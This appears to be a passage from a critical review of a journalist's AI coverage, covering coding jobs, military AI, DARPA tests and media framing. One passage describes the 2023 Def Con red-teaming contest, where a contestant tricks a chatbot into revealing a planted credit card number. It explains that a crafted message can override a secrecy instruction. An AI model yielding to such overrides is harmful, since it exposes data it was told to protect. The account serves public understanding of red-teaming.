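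Houser is less optimistic than her interviewee. She points out that programmers had years or decades to adapt to earlier changes, whereas this one is much faster, and that beginners will find it harder to enter the field. She also cites a US government forecast that computer programmer jobs will fall by 10%, or more than 13,000, between 2023 and 2033. Those figures imply that the category contains only about 130,000 to 140,000 jobs. The government counts most people who develop software under another title, so the forecast is weak evidence about software careers in general.

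The trend she describes was real. Microsoft and Google had each said that AI wrote between a fifth and a third of their code. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, expected that share to reach 95% by 2030, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write essentially all code within about a year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which is closer to Amodei's timetable than to Scott's.

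The advice about prompting has held up less well. In one 2026 test, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own code while it played the ARC-AGI-3 games, but didn't tell it the rules or the goal. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols, then a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Building a client's website is a different task, and someone still has to decide what the site is for, but careful instructions are becoming less necessary than they were when Dohmke spoke.

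His prediction that experts would move on to harder problems looks better. For Frieder's ARC entry, someone had to shrink a 176-billion-parameter model, manage its memory and run many agents at once on limited hardware. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices together. But this is one highly skilled project, and it is weak evidence about the prospects of a graduate looking for a first job. Time's *Kids Still Need to Learn to Code in the AI Era* supports Dohmke's advice but accepts that AI is eliminating entry-level technology jobs. How much of the weakness in junior hiring is due to AI remains in dispute.

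Dohmke is a good source on how GitHub built Copilot because he was there. His statement that Copilot's share of code rose from about 25% to over 40% in a year is also useful. But only GitHub could check that figure, and it depends on what the company counts as written by Copilot. He has no comparable knowledge of what employers will want in ten years. GitHub would also benefit if millions of new people started coding with its product and professionals kept paying for it, which is roughly what he predicts. He may still be right, but his confidence is weak evidence for the prediction.

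The other executives in the article don't provide an independent check. Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Google and Anthropic also sell coding tools. Baxter, in *'Learn to code' is dead*, asked several technology experts much the same question. A recent graduate, a hiring manager or a labor economist would have helped Houser's readers more than a fifth executive.

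Chollet also had an interest, since his contest made most sense if LLMs were falling short. But he had put his view to a public test that other people could pass, and they did, so it is possible to say how his argument turned out. Altman's doubt about scaling is useful because he was selling LLMs at the time, and it would have suited him to say the opposite.

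## Warnings, regulation, military AI and the framing of risk

Houser's clearest article about AI safety is a 2023 news item, "Hackers get AI to share credit card info and endorse hate speech". The hackers were competing at Def Con, an annual convention in Las Vegas, where thousands of people tried to make chatbots misbehave. This is called red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers supplied the models, and the White House backed the event.

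Houser's headline is accurate, but someone who saw only the headline could easily think a chatbot had leaked a real customer's details. In Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023), a contestant named Ben Bowman tricks a chatbot into revealing a credit card number it should have kept secret. Getting such a number was one of 20 challenges, so the organizers had presumably planted it.

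The weakness is still real, because an LLM receives its developer's instructions and the user's messages as one stream of text, and a clever message can override an instruction to keep something private. A business that lets a chatbot see customer records risks exposing real card numbers in the same way. But a contest can't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because most people aren't trying to break them, and a list of successful attacks leaves out the attempts that failed.

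Houser may have written little else about AI safety. The sampled headlines from her Freethink archive don't mention the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Nor do they mention the one-sentence statement, signed two months later by prominent researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI laws are also absent, as is alignment research, which aims to make AIs pursue the goals people intend. But the samples cover only a small part of her archive, so she could have covered all of these subjects.

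The later samples are somewhat better evidence, because by then she was mostly writing features and had more freedom to choose her subjects. The eleven AI titles from that period cover subjects such as chips, search, shipping and biology. Of these, the Pentagon article comes closest to government policy.

Regulation has since become a bigger story in the United States. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order meant to curtail state AI laws, arguing that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win a race for supremacy. The law firm Goodwin (2025) doubted that the order would work, because Congress had already failed to pass a moratorium and many new rules were about to take effect. States have continued to pass AI laws.

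### The Pentagon and the atomic bomb

The idea of a race is also central to Houser's 2024 Freethink article *How AI is rewriting Silicon Valley’s relationship with the Pentagon*. She opens in 2035, when the US military uses AI throughout its operations and autonomous drones, tanks and jets are "leading (hopefully) to fewer civilian casualties". She then turns to Pearl Harbor and the Manhattan Project, which began partly because Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that German physicists were working on an atomic bomb.

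Houser writes that if Roosevelt had ignored Einstein, or if most of the country's top scientists had refused to take part, the Allies would still have beaten Germany, but defeating Japan would probably have required an invasion, with potentially millions of casualties. She writes that a similar dilemma could arise with AI. China is developing military AI aggressively, the Pentagon is slow to adopt new technology (its nuclear weapons systems used floppy disks until 2019), and many technology leaders don't want to work with the Pentagon.

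The comparison is a poor fit. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up. The atomic bomb was also a single kind of weapon, which a government developed in secret. Military AI includes everything from navigation software to armed drones, and much of it comes from companies with civilian customers, so one country is unlikely to have it while its rivals have none.

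Houser's version of the history also ends in 1945. Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* uses the same comparison to argue the opposite, because it continues the history into the Cold War and the decades when nuclear war could have destroyed civilization. It concludes that governments should legislate now.

Both arguments depend on what rivals would do. Houser's worry is reasonable if China will build these weapons whatever happens, because an American refusal wouldn't keep them out of the world. If countries could agree on limits, a race is the outcome to avoid. According to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology, the United Nations has discussed a treaty since 2014, while more than a dozen countries have worked on highly capable versions of these weapons. The talks have not produced a binding treaty, which supports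 Houser's side of the argument, but she doesn't discuss a treaty in the main text of her article.

### Who speaks in the Pentagon article

The article quotes four people outside its timeline of past events, and only one of them, Trae Stephens, spoke to Freethink. Stephens and Palmer Luckey co-founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sells to the military. Kathleen Hicks was the deputy secretary of defense. Stephens, Luckey and Wang therefore stood to gain from larger military orders for AI, and Hicks was a senior official in the department that would place them.

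*The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also identifies him as a partner at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, which gave him a second interest. Houser describes him only as a co-founder of Anduril, although she warns that investors may abandon defense startups if small contracts don't lead to large orders. She also calls Luckey Anduril's chief executive, but Brian Schimpf holds that job.

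Houser quotes Luckey's claim that America's best technology companies "refuse to work with the military" for the first time in the country's history, and she doesn't challenge it. The claim needed checking more than his title did, because in December 2022 the Pentagon had chosen Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Luckey had a better case on weapons and on startups, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes a long estrangement between the technology industry and the military that began in the 1990s.

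Houser gives almost no space to people who object to military AI on moral grounds. She writes that some technology leaders stay away "for moral reasons" and others because small research contracts rarely lead to big orders. She returns to the contract problem several times but never explains the moral reasons. The main text doesn't mention that critics fear a machine could mistake a child's body heat for a soldier's, as Scientific American puts it, or that they object most to weapons that select and attack people without further human intervention. Anduril's counter-drone systems raise different problems from such weapons, so quoting an arms control researcher could have made the article much clearer.

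### Replicator and the money since 2024

Houser's account of the Pentagon's plans has held up better than her history. Replicator, which Hicks announced in August 2023, was meant to field several thousand "attritable" (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Hicks also had a less visible aim, which was to create a process the Pentagon could reuse to move military inventions from working prototype to production contract, a step at which many fail.

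Houser wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the Pentagon could turn its new access to talent into working systems. Her caution was justified, as the military had reportedly fielded hundreds of systems instead of thousands by the August 2025 deadline. It moved the effort to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

She was right about the larger trend. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work by nine notable AI firms. This is only about 0.6% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion, but the firms' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The Bulletin also describes people now moving between the industry and senior Pentagon jobs. Houser's article treats the distance between Silicon Valley and the military as the danger. Two years later, a reporter would have at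 least as much reason to ask whether the two had become too close.

The moral objections to military AI continued. Google had left Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018. The Pentagon continued without Google and now uses a Maven system from the data company Palantir across the department. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed publicly because the company wouldn't let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Houser's single clause on the moral objections left readers poorly prepared for such a dispute.

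### The dogfight and the tank

Two of Houser's news items from the spring of 2024 cover tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* describes a September 2023 test in which an AI flew a modified F-16 against a human pilot. In simulated fights three years earlier, the best of eight AIs had beaten a human pilot 5–0. Houser explains clearly that this win wasn't enough, because simulations never match the real world exactly and an AI that does well in one may do worse in an actual aircraft.

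The real test went well, and the safety pilots aboard the AI's jet never had to take over. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were little more than a second apart. Houser mentions only in the last section that the team hadn't disclosed who won, or whether anyone kept score. She deserves credit for including this, but the 5–0 result appears much earlier, and a hurried reader could mistake it for the result of the real fight.

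All five people Houser quotes worked for the Air Force or DARPA. One of them, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, had said that a human needs a few tenths of a second to act and an AI needs a microsecond, making its performance "orders of magnitude better". Those figures are reaction times, and a jet takes far longer than either to turn, so an AI that reacts hundreds of thousands of times faster isn't a better pilot by the same factor.

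Kendall also said the team had complied with American norms for the "safe and ethical use" of autonomous technology. The test gives some support for "safe", since the AI flew close to another aircraft without hitting it. It shows very little about whether an AI should decide whom to attack, the ethical question critics care about most. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 unmanned warplanes with AI, the first of them operating by 2028.

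The other item is "DARPA is testing this autonomous tank with glowing 'eyes'". It is based on DARPA's announcement *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), which describes a program for vehicles that drive themselves off-road. The newest vehicle weighed 12 tons, was 20 feet long and ran on tracks. DARPA was testing its driving, although the word "tank" suggests a gun. Gizmodo's *DARPA’s New 12-Ton Robot Tank Has Glowing Green Eyes for Some Reason* also mentions the lights.

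Houser opens with the danger to tank crews, including evidence that just firing a tank's gun may injure the brain. An autonomous vehicle could spare them these dangers, and the Army has since tried the idea on an especially dangerous job, though only in a demonstration. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes how Army engineers used the vehicle in October 2025 for combat breaching, or clearing a path through an enemy's obstacles. Protecting one's own soldiers is the easiest argument for such machines, and a fuller article would also have considered the people on the other side.

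### What counts as bad news

Framing is the choice of headline, opening, sources and emphasis that guides how readers understand a subject. Houser's features often present faster progress in AI as desirable. The Pentagon article opens with a hopeful picture of 2035. The Chollet article opens in 2030, when AGI has arrived and is about to do a great deal of good, and presents a technology that may be delaying AGI as the main problem.

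The alarming phrase "threatens to kill" in the headline about model collapse refers to AI progress, so the headline is less of an exception than it seems. The reader is meant to worry that AI will stop improving, much as the Pentagon article gives Americans reason to worry about falling behind. Someone who signed the 2023 pause letter might have welcomed a slowdown. In the article on the Def Con contest, by contrast, the danger is what a working AI might do to people.

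Houser qualifies her optimism. The first paragraph of the Pentagon article includes both "Hopefully" and "that's one future, anyway", and she labels her account of the future "Where we're going (maybe)". The summary under the model collapse headline is also milder than the headline itself, saying that the problem "could put a ceiling" on improvement. These small hedges show that the outcome is uncertain, but not that some people would dislike it even if everything worked.

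Houser's endings favor the people closest to the technology. The Pentagon article ends with Stephens urging the United States to build and deploy AI quickly because "our adversaries are not slowing down". The dogfight article ends with the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, who expects the lessons from the dogfight to apply to every autonomous system. Quoting either man is reasonable, but no one answers them, and readers can easily mistake a final quotation for the writer's conclusion.

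Other writers at Freethink have been more openly dismissive of AI risk. The 2025 article "Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic" criticizes news outlets for quoting warnings of catastrophe without mentioning the two main movements behind them, presumably effective altruism and the rationalist community. This criticism is fair, because readers should know about a source's ties to a cause, and it applies equally to coverage of an arms manufacturer who warns about China. The summary of another article, "The AI vibe shift: From doom to realism", contrasts existential anxiety with "more realistic concerns" about work, which treats a disputed question as settled.

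Freethink's AI coverage isn't uniform, though. It includes an interview with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, and a piece on whether AI will "supercharge hacking". None of this is evidence of Houser's own views, even where it was published while she was an editor.

### Reporting on solutions

Freethink responds to negative news by reporting on solutions, and there is a good case for doing so. News that only describes a threat can frighten people without telling them what anyone could do about it. In an experiment published in 2019 as *Solutions Journalism*, Karen McIntyre found that readers felt less negative when a story about a social problem included an effective solution. They also liked the story more, but they were no more likely to act on the problem.

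One Freethink piece covers "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are human. It quotes researchers who warn that deceptive AI activity "could overwhelm the internet", describes their proposed remedy and raises the question of what unintended consequences it might have.

Houser's article on model collapse left out a partial remedy, which is to keep some of the original human data. Including it would have made the article both more hopeful and more accurate. Without it, the article made the problem look worse than it was, whereas critics of solutions journalism usually complain that it plays problems down.

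The Pentagon article has the opposite fault. The solution it covers is to buy more AI from technology companies, and most of the people describing the problem are selling that AI. Buying more makes sense if the problem is that America might lose a race, but it could make things worse if the problem is that several countries are building weapons nobody can reliably control. A reporter who focuses on solutions has to find out who defined the problem, and Houser doesn't do enough of that here.

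### How other sites used her articles

Websites that reused Houser's work often took only the beginning. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, reposted the openings of both the tank and dogfight articles on its blog. BeSpacific, a blog about law and libraries, did the same with the Big Think version of the model collapse article. The dogfight opening includes Kendall's statement about ethics, but the admission that nobody had announced a winner comes at the end of the full article, so people who read only the repost would miss it.

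Mind Matters' *Programmer* makes more use of the Chollet article. Mind Matters belongs to the Walter Bradley Center, which promotes "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". *Programmer* quotes Houser and Chollet at length, including the passage where she says it's too soon to know which kind of AI will lead to AGI. It then raises the possibility that AGI is impossible in principle and suggests there is probably a "hard ceiling", as with time travel.

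Chollet wouldn't recognize this as his view, since he had put up prize money to encourage people to build AGI. The argument for a ceiling is that computers can only compute, while humans can think things that no computation could produce. The first claim is true, but the second is in dispute, and Mind Matters supports it mainly by citing a computer engineer and a programmer who believe it. One of them appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what step-by-step procedures can calculate and doesn't show that human thought goes beyond them.

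Houser quoted Chollet accurately, and she can't control how others use her reporting. But "dead end" was an easy phrase to borrow. Mind Matters put it in a headline and applied it to chatbots in general, and from that claim it was easy to go on to doubt that any machine could think.
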